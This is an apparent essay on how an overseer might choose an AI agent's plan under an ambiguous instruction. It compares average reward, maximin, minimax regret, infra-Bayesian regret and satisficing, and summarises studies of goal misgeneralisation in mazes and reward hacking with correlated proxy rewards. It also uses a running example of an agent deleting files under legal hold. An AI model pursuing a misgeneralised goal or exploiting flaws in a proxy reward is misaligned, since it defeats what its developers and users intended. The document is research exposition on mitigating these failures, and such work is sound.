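An overseer can apply each criterion to plans that an agent proposes, but a developer can also build a criterion into training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in a simulated environment, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its policy to raise that score. Developers usually aim for the highest average reward across the training situations, but researchers have also tried aiming for the smallest maximum regret or the highest worst-case reward.

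### Learning the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent receives the correct reward in training but learns a different goal that coincided with it during training. In new situations the agent is still competent but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to run to that corner and ignore cheese anywhere else.

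Each maze is called a level. On most training levels, every policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese, so the reward on these levels does not discourage the wrong goal of reaching the corner. A level is revealing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls short of the best achievable true reward by more than a set amount C. Goal misgeneralisation is a danger when revealing levels are rare in training and common in use.

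The first theorem concerns training for the highest average reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is revealing. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each revealing one, so its average is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops at a policy whose average is within some margin ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, that can be the policy with the wrong goal. If a share β of the levels it meets after training is revealing, its average there can fall more than βC short of the best. With α and ε both at 1 per cent, the mouse could pass training and then fail almost everywhere. The theorem proves that this can happen but gives no estimate of how likely it is.

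The second theorem concerns minimax regret. The mouse sees the maze it is in, so a single policy could be optimal on every level and have a maximum regret of 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, so its expected regret stays at most ε even if the distribution over those levels shifts.

This second result would make an excellent certificate, but it assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, and an agent cannot observe what the manager meant. In the shared-drive example, the smallest maximum regret was 30 rather than 0 because no plan suits all three readings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound for policies with incomplete information that allows for the regret no policy can avoid.

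### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments to test the theory. They varied the share of revealing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The baselines had either no revealing levels or only revealing levels.

| Environment | Usual training level | Revealing level | Wrong goal | Revealing share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
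| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect more keys than the chests require | About 10% |

Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mix. When revealing levels made up less of that mix than the shares in the table, agents did well on the usual levels but poorly on the revealing ones. They still reached the corner or the dish on revealing levels, so they had learned to navigate, but to the wrong goal. Longer training helped only a little. In the dish environment, when revealing levels were very rare, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training protected against the wrong goal less well than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

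The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. Robust prioritised level replay can reuse only levels already drawn from the fixed mix, while ACCEL also edits stored levels to make similar ones, for example by moving a wall. Both methods raised the share of revealing levels in training in nearly every test. With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly when 1 per cent of levels were revealing, and some did so at lower shares.

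To calculate regret, these methods need an estimate of the best achievable score. One version used the highest score the agent had reached on the level. Another solved each maze exactly with a search algorithm, which is possible in a toy environment but rarely outside one. With exact scores, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three environments at every non-zero share tested. In the keys and chests environment, it did worse than ordinary training when it used estimated scores. The agent rarely reached high scores by luck on levels with few chests, so the estimate of the best score was too low there, and the estimated regret was small even when the agent performed poorly.

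An overseer who certifies a maximum regret should state how the developer calculated the best achievable score. Basing it on the agent's own record understates regret where the agent has never done well. The search for bad levels can also miss some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese to 122 positions in one maze and found blind spots where an otherwise successful agent failed. When training contained no revealing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

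What an agent learns also depends on how its input represents the environment. In the dish environment, the input gave the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the input gave each position once, ordinary training worked much better when revealing levels were rare. An overseer who checked only the reward and the training levels would miss this influence.

The study has a more basic limit for an overseer with an ambiguous instruction, because the correct reward was available throughout training, including on revealing levels. In the shared-drive example, this would mean that the developer could already score the deletion of files under legal hold at −80 whenever the agent did it in training. Minimax regret then helps the agent learn an intention that the developer can recognise, but it does not determine which of three intentions the developer should reward. Abdel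 Sadek and colleagues leave to future work goals that are uncertain in such rare cases.

### Maximin in the same mazes

In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace regret with maximin, so the program that selects levels looks for those with the lowest reward. In some mazes a wall blocks the way to the cheese, and every policy scores 0. Since 0 is then every policy's worst score, maximin ranks a mouse that always runs to the corner as highly as one that finds the cheese wherever it can. They prove more generally that a maximin policy need not score higher on any level than the best achievable score on the worst level.

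The results were even worse than the theorem requires, because the agents also performed badly on the usual levels. They hadn't learned even the wrong goal well. For most training mixes in the corner environment, about 80 per cent of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of the usual levels, so the agents were mostly practising on mazes they could learn nothing from. Every policy has a regret of 0 on an unsolvable level, so minimax regret avoids this problem, as it did with the reading under which the manager wanted more storage.

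### Training against the worst reward that fits a proxy

Developers often have only a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward they intend. Reward hacking is the exploitation of flaws in such a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, adopt a precise definition from earlier work by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, reward hacking has occurred if training on the proxy yields a policy with a lower true reward than a reference policy, which is an existing policy such as one that imitates human-designed controllers.

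The Max-Min method assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Many possible true rewards meet this condition, and each is one reading of the intended behaviour. The method trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them, which is maximin over readings. This setup is closer to an overseer's problem than the maze experiments are, because nobody reveals the true reward during training.

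To derive the training objective, write P for the proxy and R for a candidate true reward, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. Write E_ref and E_new for averages under the reference policy and the new one. The correlation describes the reference policy's behaviour, but the developer wants to know how the new policy will do. A change of measure connects the two. Let L be how many times as often the new policy takes an action in a situation as the reference policy does. Then

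E_new(R) = E_ref(L × R)

Next, split R into a part that follows the proxy and a part Z that is uncorrelated with it, where Z also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

R = rP + √(1 − r²) × Z

The worst Z is most negative where the new policy has increased its visits by more than the proxy accounts for. The variance of L under the reference policy is a standard measure of the distance between the two policies, the chi-squared divergence χ². The proxy accounts for E_new(P)² of that variance, and the worst Z turns the remainder into a loss. The lowest possible average true reward is therefore

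r × E_new(P) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E_new(P)²)

Liu and colleagues derive this formula with Lagrange multipliers and confirm that it is the true minimum with a geometric argument like the one above. The first term rewards a high proxy score, and the second penalises departures from the reference policy that the proxy does not explain. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens.

Suppose a reference agent on the shared drive deletes, compresses, removes duplicates and empties the bins equally often. The proxy is space freed, which scores 1 for deleting and compressing and −1 for the other two, and its correlation with the true reward, r, is 0.8. An agent that always deletes has a proxy score of 1 and a χ² of 3, so its guarantee is 0.8 − 0.6 × √2, or about −0.05. An agent that deletes half the time and compresses half the time has the same proxy score, but its χ² is 1 and its guarantee is 0.8.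 The proxy gives deleting and compressing the same score, so either one could have a low true reward, but with a correlation of 0.8 their true rewards must average 0.8.

That guarantee applies to an average over many actions, and half of those actions are deletions. An overseer who would refuse a lottery that includes deleting evidence should refuse this policy for the same reason.

The guarantee also requires that the correlation be right and that the new policy reach only situations that the reference policy reaches. If both conditions hold, the new policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least the amount in the formula. The correlation gives no information about situations that the reference policy never reaches, and the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. The method therefore can't certify an agent that finds an entirely new way to free up space.

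### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared Max-Min with ORPO, Laidlaw's earlier method, which also penalises departures from a reference policy but trusts a single proxy. They used five simulated tasks:

- In Traffic, self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The proxy rewards speed where the true reward counts commuting time.
- In Pandemic, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits their political cost.
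- In Glucose, the agent doses insulin. The proxy measures the patient's costs and the true reward measures health risk.
- In Tomato, the agent waters plants on a grid, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a language model answers prompts. A small model supplies the proxy score and a much larger one supplies the true score.

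The reference policy scores 0 on the scale used here:

| Task | r | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

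Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks, and it beat the reference policy on true reward in each of them. ORPO fell below the reference policy in Pandemic, which is reward hacking by definition. But Max-Min's true reward was between a quarter and just over a third lower than ORPO's in Traffic, Tomato and RLHF, as one would expect from a conservative, worst-case method. Part of this gap may be due to tuning, since ORPO's settings come from a search that used the true reward, which a developer would not normally have.

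All the worst-case figures are negative, which makes them less reassuring than the comparison suggests. The reference policy averages exactly 0 under every reward in the set, so a perfect maximin optimiser would never choose a policy with a worst case below 0. An overseer who followed the criterion strictly would keep the reference policy and reject all ten trained policies in the table. Training moved towards the maximin solution but evidently did not reach it. The figures also leave out situations that the reference policy never reached. Max-Min entered none of these in Traffic but entered a few in Tomato, which breached the coverage condition there.

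Better estimation accounts for some of Max-Min's advantage. Outside RLHF, both methods rely on an estimate of L, and the original ORPO program barely trained the network that produces it. When Liu and colleagues trained the network properly, ORPO's worst case improved from −19,600 to −13,500 in Traffic and from −27.5 to −8.8 in Glucose. In Tomato it reached −1.1, slightly better than Max-Min, though ORPO went more often to places the reference policy never visited.

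The correlation r is a further problem for a certificate. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case. But r also determines which rewards count as possible, so this is like choosing the list of readings that makes the guarantee look best. The worst case of the selected Traffic policy is −2,795 if r is 0.1, −268 if r is 0.3 and −22 if r is 0.9. The r used in training also affects the policy's true reward. On the original scale, the reference policy's true reward in Traffic was −1,004. Max-Min did better than this with r at 0.3 or 0.4 but worse at the other seven values, scoring −1,428 with r at 0.1.

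Measuring the correlation would be more defensible. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's actions, computing a confidence interval for r, and training with its lower end. For an agent working on shared drives, a manager could grade a few hundred past actions. The sample would need to include drives under legal hold, or the estimate would miss the cases where space freed is most misleading.

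Liu and colleagues also tried a smaller set of rewards, limited to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with no negative weights. The resulting policy recovered almost all the lost reward in Traffic, scoring 16.5, and had the highest true reward in Pandemic, at 3.7. Its worst cases within the smaller set were positive, at 0.20 and 0.65, but fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the researchers recalculated them with the features of the true reward, including ones missing from training. Max-Min's worst cases under these weighted sums were already negative and hardly changed. Narrowing the set thus made the policy less conservative, but its positive guarantees did not hold when the true reward depended on a feature missing from training.

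### Regret and worst cases in planning

Researchers compared the two criteria in planning before they applied them to goal misgeneralisation. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) studies a planner with a list of possible models of its environment, which differ in the costs and outcomes of actions. The planner must choose a policy in advance without knowing which model is right. A standard worst-case planner assumes that an opponent can pick the worst model again at every step, which makes the calculation easy but the plans very cautious.

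Rigter and colleagues showed how to calculate regret step by step. The regret of an action is its cost, plus the lowest expected cost from the state it leads to, minus the lowest expected cost from the state where it was taken. Adding up the regrets of the actions gives the regret of the policy. If the uncertainties at different steps are independent, the method finds the minimax-regret policy exactly.

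They are usually related, as with a speaker's intention. Suppose a manager gives one instruction for two shared drives, and the agent deletes unopened files on one and archives old projects on the other. The total regret is 80 under reading 1, 60 under reading 2 and 130 under reading 3, so the largest is 130. If the manager could mean something different for each drive, the largest would be 90 + 80 = 170. That figure is still a valid upper limit when the manager means the same thing for both drives, but the total regret can't reach it.

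Rigter and colleagues reduce this excess by letting the opponent change the model only every n steps. They prove that the calculated regret is an upper bound on the policy's true maximum regret, and that multiplying n by a whole number never raises the lowest bound the planner can achieve. An overseer could put this bound in a certificate, and use more computation if the bound is too loose to be useful.

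The tests covered medical treatment, rescue routes through swamps and obstacles, and an underwater glider in real forecasts of Norwegian Sea currents. The planner generally had a lower maximum regret than the worst-case planner, and larger values of n reduced it further. On larger sets of new models, it still did well in the medical and rescue tasks, but the methods' results were closer for the glider. Maximum regret was the only measure of plan quality in these tests, and the worst-case planner was not trying to minimise it. The results therefore show that the algorithm works, but not that an overseer should prefer the regret criterion.

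### What a direct comparison would need

None of the three studies trained agents under both criteria on a goal that was itself ambiguous:

| Study | What was uncertain | What was known or fixed | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Which levels the agent would meet | The true reward | True reward on revealing levels |
| Liu and colleagues | The true reward | The proxy, the reference policy and r | Worst-case and true reward |
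| Rigter and colleagues | Costs and the effects of actions | A finite list of models | Maximum regret |

Maximin failed completely in the mazes but produced usable policies in Liu and colleagues' tasks. The difference in set-up probably explains much of this. An unsolvable maze gives every policy the same worst-case score. Liu and colleagues give every candidate reward the same mean under the reference policy, so no reward in the set can make every policy score very low. Their results therefore do not show how maximin would behave with readings under which no policy can score well. They propose a combined method that would minimise the largest regret across values of r, using the worst case within each value, but they did not run it.

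A direct test would use one environment and one list of readings, with the values on a common scale and the true reading hidden from the agent. Researchers would train separate agents for the highest average, the highest worst case and the smallest maximum regret, with the same starting policy and amount of training. They would report all three measures for every agent, along with how often each did something irreversible and harmful. They would also calculate the best achievable score under each reading exactly, so that errors in estimating regret didn't count against the regret criterion. A second round could use estimates of these scores and include true readings missing from the training list.

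The test would also need cases where the criteria select different actions. The shared drive would be a poor test case with equal weights on the readings, because averaging and minimax regret both select compressing. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, averaging selects deleting, minimax regret selects compressing and maximin selects removing duplicates, so the three agents should learn visibly different behaviour.

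## Regret measured against the best possible guarantee

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, regret is the shortfall from what a planner could guarantee if they knew part of what the overseer does not and had to assume the worst about the rest. This standard falls between maximin, where the overseer assumes the worst about everything they do not know, and ordinary regret, which compares each plan with the choice of someone who knows everything.

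On the shared drive, suppose the planner knows whether the files are under legal hold but not whether the manager would rather delete or archive. The overseer then has two hypotheses: "no hold", which contains readings 1 and 2, and "hold", which contains only reading 3. A plan's guarantee under a hypothesis is its lowest value across the readings in it:

| Plan | Guarantee, no hold | Guarantee, hold | Shortfall, no hold | Shortfall, hold | Largest shortfall |
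|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Remove duplicates | 10 | **10** | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Remove duplicates and empty the bins | 20 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Compress old projects | **60** | 0 | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| Delete unopened files | 30 | −80 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Archive old projects | 20 | −30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The best possible guarantee is 60 without a hold and 10 with one. Compressing falls short of this by at most 10, and removing duplicates falls short by up to 50.

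How the readings are grouped into hypotheses determines how cautious the criterion is. If all three readings are in one hypothesis, the criterion is maximin and selects removing duplicates. If each reading has its own hypothesis, the criterion is ordinary minimax regret. The overseer need not worry much about the grouping here, because the criterion selects compressing unless all three readings are grouped together.

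The grouping matters more with the payroll reading, under which deleting scored 50 and everything else scored −100. If that reading joins readings 1 and 2, or stands alone, deleting wins. If it joins reading 3, the best guarantee under the combined hypothesis is only −80, so compressing wins, with a largest shortfall of 20 against 30 for deleting. An overseer could get either answer by regrouping, so the grouping needs a justification. The theory suggests separating the possibilities that the agent could learn to tell apart and keeping the others together. The agent could learn from the legal department whether there is a hold, but the manager may never have decided between deleting and archiving.

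### Hypotheses that leave things open

A conventional Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of how its environment behaves, and shifts probability towards those that fit its observations. The usual proofs that it will come to act well assume that the true description is on the list. That is implausible for an agent in the physical world, which contains other agents as complicated as itself. Kosoy explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that she and her colleagues devised infra-Bayesianism to avoid this assumption, drawing on imprecise probability. Each hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is a partial description, which fixes some regularities and leaves a credal set for the rest. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities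 are a fairly good description of the objects it moves, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates what can go wrong when the truth is not among the possibilities a learner considers. The learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, but the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. However many flips it has seen, at the end of each long run the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear in the next one.

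A second example in the same article involves a bettor, Bob, and two yes-or-no questions. Bob thinks each answer is equally likely. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so betting looks worthwhile. But the opponent who picks the question can predict both Bob's answers and the correct ones. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so in three rounds out of four the opponent can pick one he gets wrong, and he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian bettor leaves the opponent's choice of question open, finds that every bet has a negative worst case, and declines. Γ-maximin's reluctance to bet, which earlier gave up a certain gain, prevents a loss here. Bob could also avoid the loss by allowing for the possibility that the question depends on his answer, so the example counts against lists that omit this possibility more than against exact probabilities.

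### Robust bandits

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define the criterion for a simple repeated problem. A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the result only for the arm it picked. In a robust bandit, an adversary first picks the true hypothesis h* from a list that the learner knows. Each of T rounds then has three steps:

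1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from h*(x), the credal set that the true hypothesis allows for that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

The worst-case value of an arm under a hypothesis h, the best such value, and the regret are

v_h(x) = min E_P[r(x, y)], taking the minimum over all P in h(x)

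V_h = max v_h(x), taking the maximum over all arms x

R_T = T × V* − E[total reward over T rounds]

where V* is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis. On the shared drive, V_h is 60 for "no hold" and 10 for "hold". Because the last formula uses the reward the learner actually receives, regret can be negative. If there is no hold and the manager meant reading 1, compressing scores 70, which is 10 above the guarantee.

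Research on learning against an adversary more often compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy rejected that benchmark because, in some multi-step tasks, regret against it must grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their own benchmark is easier to meet, but it still sets a high standard when several hypotheses are true at once. If there is no hold, then "no hold" is true, and so is the vaguer hypothesis that the manager could mean any of the three readings. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis must average about 60 or more, even though the vaguer hypothesis guarantees only 10.

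The learner's average shortfall can approach zero under every hypothesis because it can respond to what it sees over many rounds. In a single choice, the overseer has to accept a shortfall under one hypothesis to avoid a larger one under another.

### How the learner reaches the guarantee

Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm for the linear case. The arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome. The adversary chooses any part of the average outcome that the equations leave open. The learner starts with a small region of arm-and-outcome combinations that it treats as possible. It scores each arm by its lowest reward in that region, plays the highest-scoring arm for a block of rounds, and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside it.

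This method is optimistic, because a bad outcome counts against an arm only once there is evidence for it. If a block's average outcome falls inside the region, the learner has earned about as much as it expected. Otherwise it may have earned much less, but it uses the new evidence to enlarge the region. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a fixed factor, so the number of blocks with such a shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the block length.

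With blocks of a fixed length, regret grows as T^(2/3). GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, improved this to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The improved learner penalises outcomes outside the region instead of excluding them, and ends a block as soon as the evidence against its estimate is strong enough. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, total regret drops from 10,000 to 1,000, or from 0.01 to 0.001 per round. No learner can do better than √T in general, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which have the same limit. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds.

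Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, if the arms form a cube, or if the equations multiply the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis's parameters together. In these cases, finding the arm with the best guarantee is hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also found a case in which finding that arm is easy but learning is still hard. An existing algorithm efficiently handles any short list of arms, such as an overseer's list of six plans.

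Appel and Kosoy's own bounds cover a wider range of problems, including multi-step tasks, but come without an efficient algorithm. Their learner chooses actions that either earn close to the guarantee or help to distinguish the hypotheses. Its predictions come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it, and a pessimist profits if the market predicts too much reward. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so nobody can profit indefinitely and the total error stays small.

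The pessimist is needed because a prediction can be wrong without conflicting with a partial hypothesis. If a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the arm's actual reward is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is still too high. The bound on how far the predictions conflict with a true hypothesis grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so going from 10 to 1,000 hypotheses adds only about 4.6. Under maximin, adding a reading can lower the guarantee but never raise it. Adding the reading as a separate hypothesis gives the learner more to find out but leaves the other hypotheses' guarantees unchanged.

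### Is the theory too pessimistic?

Critics find it odd to choose policies by their worst case. In the worst case a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans their day around that. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent would not either. One of its hypotheses can put a low limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent would learn to rely on that limit. On this view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. A hypothesis under which every action is equally bad also does not affect the agent's choice.

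This is a good answer for an agent that has time to learn, but a weaker one for an overseer with a single request, who must decide before any learning takes place.

The benchmark can also be too low. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns it, and then has a run of good luck that none of its hypotheses accounts for. Its total reward is now well above the guarantee, so it could touch the stove again and still have low regret. Something similar could happen with a hundred shared drives. If there is no hold, the guarantee for all of them is 6,000 points. If the manager always means reading 1, an agent that compresses 86 drives and does nothing on the other 14 scores 6,020. It has no regret, although compressing every drive would have scored 7,000.

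Listing reading 1 as a separate hypothesis would raise the benchmark to 100 points a drive and expose the waste, but no list can anticipate every kind of good luck. Defenders of the theory concede that a regret bound does not rule out touching the stove. They expect a sensible algorithm to avoid it anyway, because such an algorithm follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis and would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm, which acts on an optimistic estimate of what is possible, broadly works this way. But an overseer who accepts this defence is relying more on the algorithm than on the bound, and should find out which algorithm the agent uses.

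### Traps

All these bounds also require that the learner can recover from its mistakes. A trap is an action with irreversible consequences. Suppose that in one environment action X leads to permanent success and Y to permanent failure, and that in another environment the results are swapped. The learner's first action risks permanent failure, and it cannot use what it learns from that action. No learner can have low regret in both environments, whether its hypotheses are complete or partial. Bandit problems exclude traps by assumption, because the same arms are available in every round and the rewards stay within a fixed range.

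Deleting files under legal hold is a trap. A learner working through a hundred drives might delete the files on one of them to see what happens. If the files turn out to be evidence, the learner falls 90 points short of the guarantee on that drive, or 0.9 points per drive on average. By the standards of a regret bound, this is a reasonable loss to accept for the information, but the company's lawyers would judge the loss on that drive alone. A minimum acceptable score of 0 would prevent such experiments, since it already rules out deletion.

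### A working agent with two arms

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. Its beliefs are a finite set of pairs, each consisting of a scaled probability distribution and a number called an offset. Under each pair, a policy's value is its scaled expected reward plus the offset. The agent picks the policy whose lowest value across the pairs is highest. After an observation, the agent scales each distribution by the probability that distribution gave the observation, and increases the offset by the reward it would have expected from the alternative observations. It then rescales the whole set.

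The offsets keep the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan, which Γ-maximin can fail to do. Suppose an observation had a 50 per cent chance under distribution A and a 1 per cent chance under distribution B, and the agent expected 100 points if it observed anything else. Before rescaling, a plan that earns x points after the observation is worth 50 + 0.5x under A and 99 + 0.01x under B, so A is the worst case whenever x is below 100. Without the offsets, the values would be 0.5x and 0.01x, and for any positive x the agent would plan around B, even though B made the observation much less likely.

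One test used two arms whose chances of paying out could change every round, between 30 and 70 per cent for arm 1 and between 40 and 80 per cent for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4 a round. At worst, this earns an average of 0.3 a round less than pulling arm 1 would have, whereas always pulling arm 1 can earn 0.5 less than pulling arm 2. The comparison with Bayesian agents was weak because each of them was certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled arm 2.

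In another test, the agent had to learn which of two arms gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and which did so 30 per cent of the time. In risky worlds, pulling the better-rewarded arm could also lose the agent 1,000 points. The reported regrets imply that this happened on 1 per cent of pulls and that each run lasted 100 rounds. The two Bayesian agents started with an estimate of the chance that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to this. The greedy Bayesian agent pulled the arm with the higher expected reward. The other used Thompson sampling, which means it drew one possible world at random from its current beliefs and acted as though that world were the true one.

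| Risky worlds | Agent | Initial estimate of risk | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960.0 | 65.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
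| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with an accurate estimate of the risk, and far better than Bayesian agents that badly underestimated it. When most worlds were safe, it had no catastrophes, but it pulled the worse arm almost every time, and its median regret was about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. The arm that gives a reward more often earns 0.4 points more per pull in a safe world and loses an extra 10 on average in a risky one, so it has the better average when the chance of a risky world is below 4 per cent. A worst-case agent could also have chosen that arm if its credal set had capped the chance below that figure.

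The experiment barely tests the theory's original purpose. The Bayesian agents always had the true world among their hypotheses and were wrong only about the probabilities. Aryal and colleagues also measured ordinary regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world, rather than the shortfall from the best guarantee. Their program handles only a few hypotheses, a finite number of outcomes and decisions with no lasting effects, a much simpler setting than that of an agent managing a company's files.

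### From uncertain environments to uncertain intentions

Infra-Bayesianism mostly concerns an uncertain environment. In a robust bandit, the learner knows the reward function but not which outcomes its actions will bring. The agent on the shared drive can predict fairly well what its commands will do to the files, but it does not know how much the manager will like the result. The mathematics still applies if we treat the manager's judgement as part of the outcome. Kosoy and Pathak similarly show that ordinary linear bandits are a special case of their setting by letting the outcome be the reward itself, so that r(x, y) = y. The outcome of compressing would then be a score from the manager, and the hypothesis "no hold" would allow any distribution of scores with an average between 60 and 70.

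For this to work, the manager has to score every action promptly and accurately, on a scale that means the same under every reading. If a court asks for a document a year after the agent deleted it, the agent will have spent that year learning from its scores that deletion is a success. There also have to be many requests, similar enough for one hypothesis to hold for all of them. The manager's meaning may vary between requests within that hypothesis, since the bound already allows for an adversary who varies it. The learning results do not apply to a single instruction with no feedback. In that case the overseer has only the table of shortfalls and has to defend how the readings are grouped.

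## Plans that are good enough under most readings

An overseer who has to decide on a single instruction may not need the best plan by any standard. A plan that does acceptably well under every reading, or nearly every reading, may be enough. The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of a shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished, medium-sized apple for under three dollars a pound and takes the first one that qualifies. Robust satisficing applies the idea to uncertainty. The overseer sets an acceptable level t and prefers the plan that reaches it across the widest range of possibilities. In the simplest version, this means counting readings:

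coverage(x) = the number of readings r for which u(x, r) ≥ t

On the shared drive, the choice depends heavily on the level:

| Acceptable level | Plans with the highest coverage | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Do nothing, remove duplicates, empty the bins, compress | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | Remove duplicates | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | Empty the bins, compress, delete, archive | 2 of 3 |
| 50 | Compress | 2 of 3 |
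| 80 | Delete, archive | 1 of 3 |
| 95 | Delete | 1 of 3 |

At level 50, compressing passes under readings 1 and 2, deleting passes only under reading 1, and archiving passes only under reading 2. Removing duplicates passes under no reading. At level 0, compressing and doing nothing pass under the same number of readings.

The level influences which plan is chosen, much as probabilities do in an average. Raising it can shift the choice from a cautious plan to a gamble. At a level of 95, the rule selects deletion because no other plan reaches that score under any reading. The size of a failure also makes no difference, so a score of −80 under reading 3 counts the same as a score of 94. An overseer who sets a demanding level therefore also needs a minimum acceptable score.

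The choice of plan can also depend on how the overseer counts readings. At level 80, deleting and archiving each pass under one reading. If the overseer splits reading 1 into four close variants, deleting passes under four readings and archiving under one. Splitting reading 2 instead reverses this. At level 50, splitting readings makes no difference, because compressing passes under every reading where any other plan passes.

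Acceptable levels have an advantage over regret because the readings need not share a scale. The manager could set a level of 50 for readings 1 and 2, and the legal department could set a level of 0, meaning no harm done, for reading 3. Compressing is then the only plan that passes under all three. Multiplying every value under reading 3 by ten changed the minimax-regret choice, but it doesn't change which plans pass here. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* warns that groups may find it hard to agree on what is satisfactory, or even on which goods to consider. Letting each side set the level for its own reading avoids part of that difficulty, but the result still depends on the levels. If the legal department set a level of 5 instead of 0, compressing would fail under reading 3.

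### Robust Decision Making

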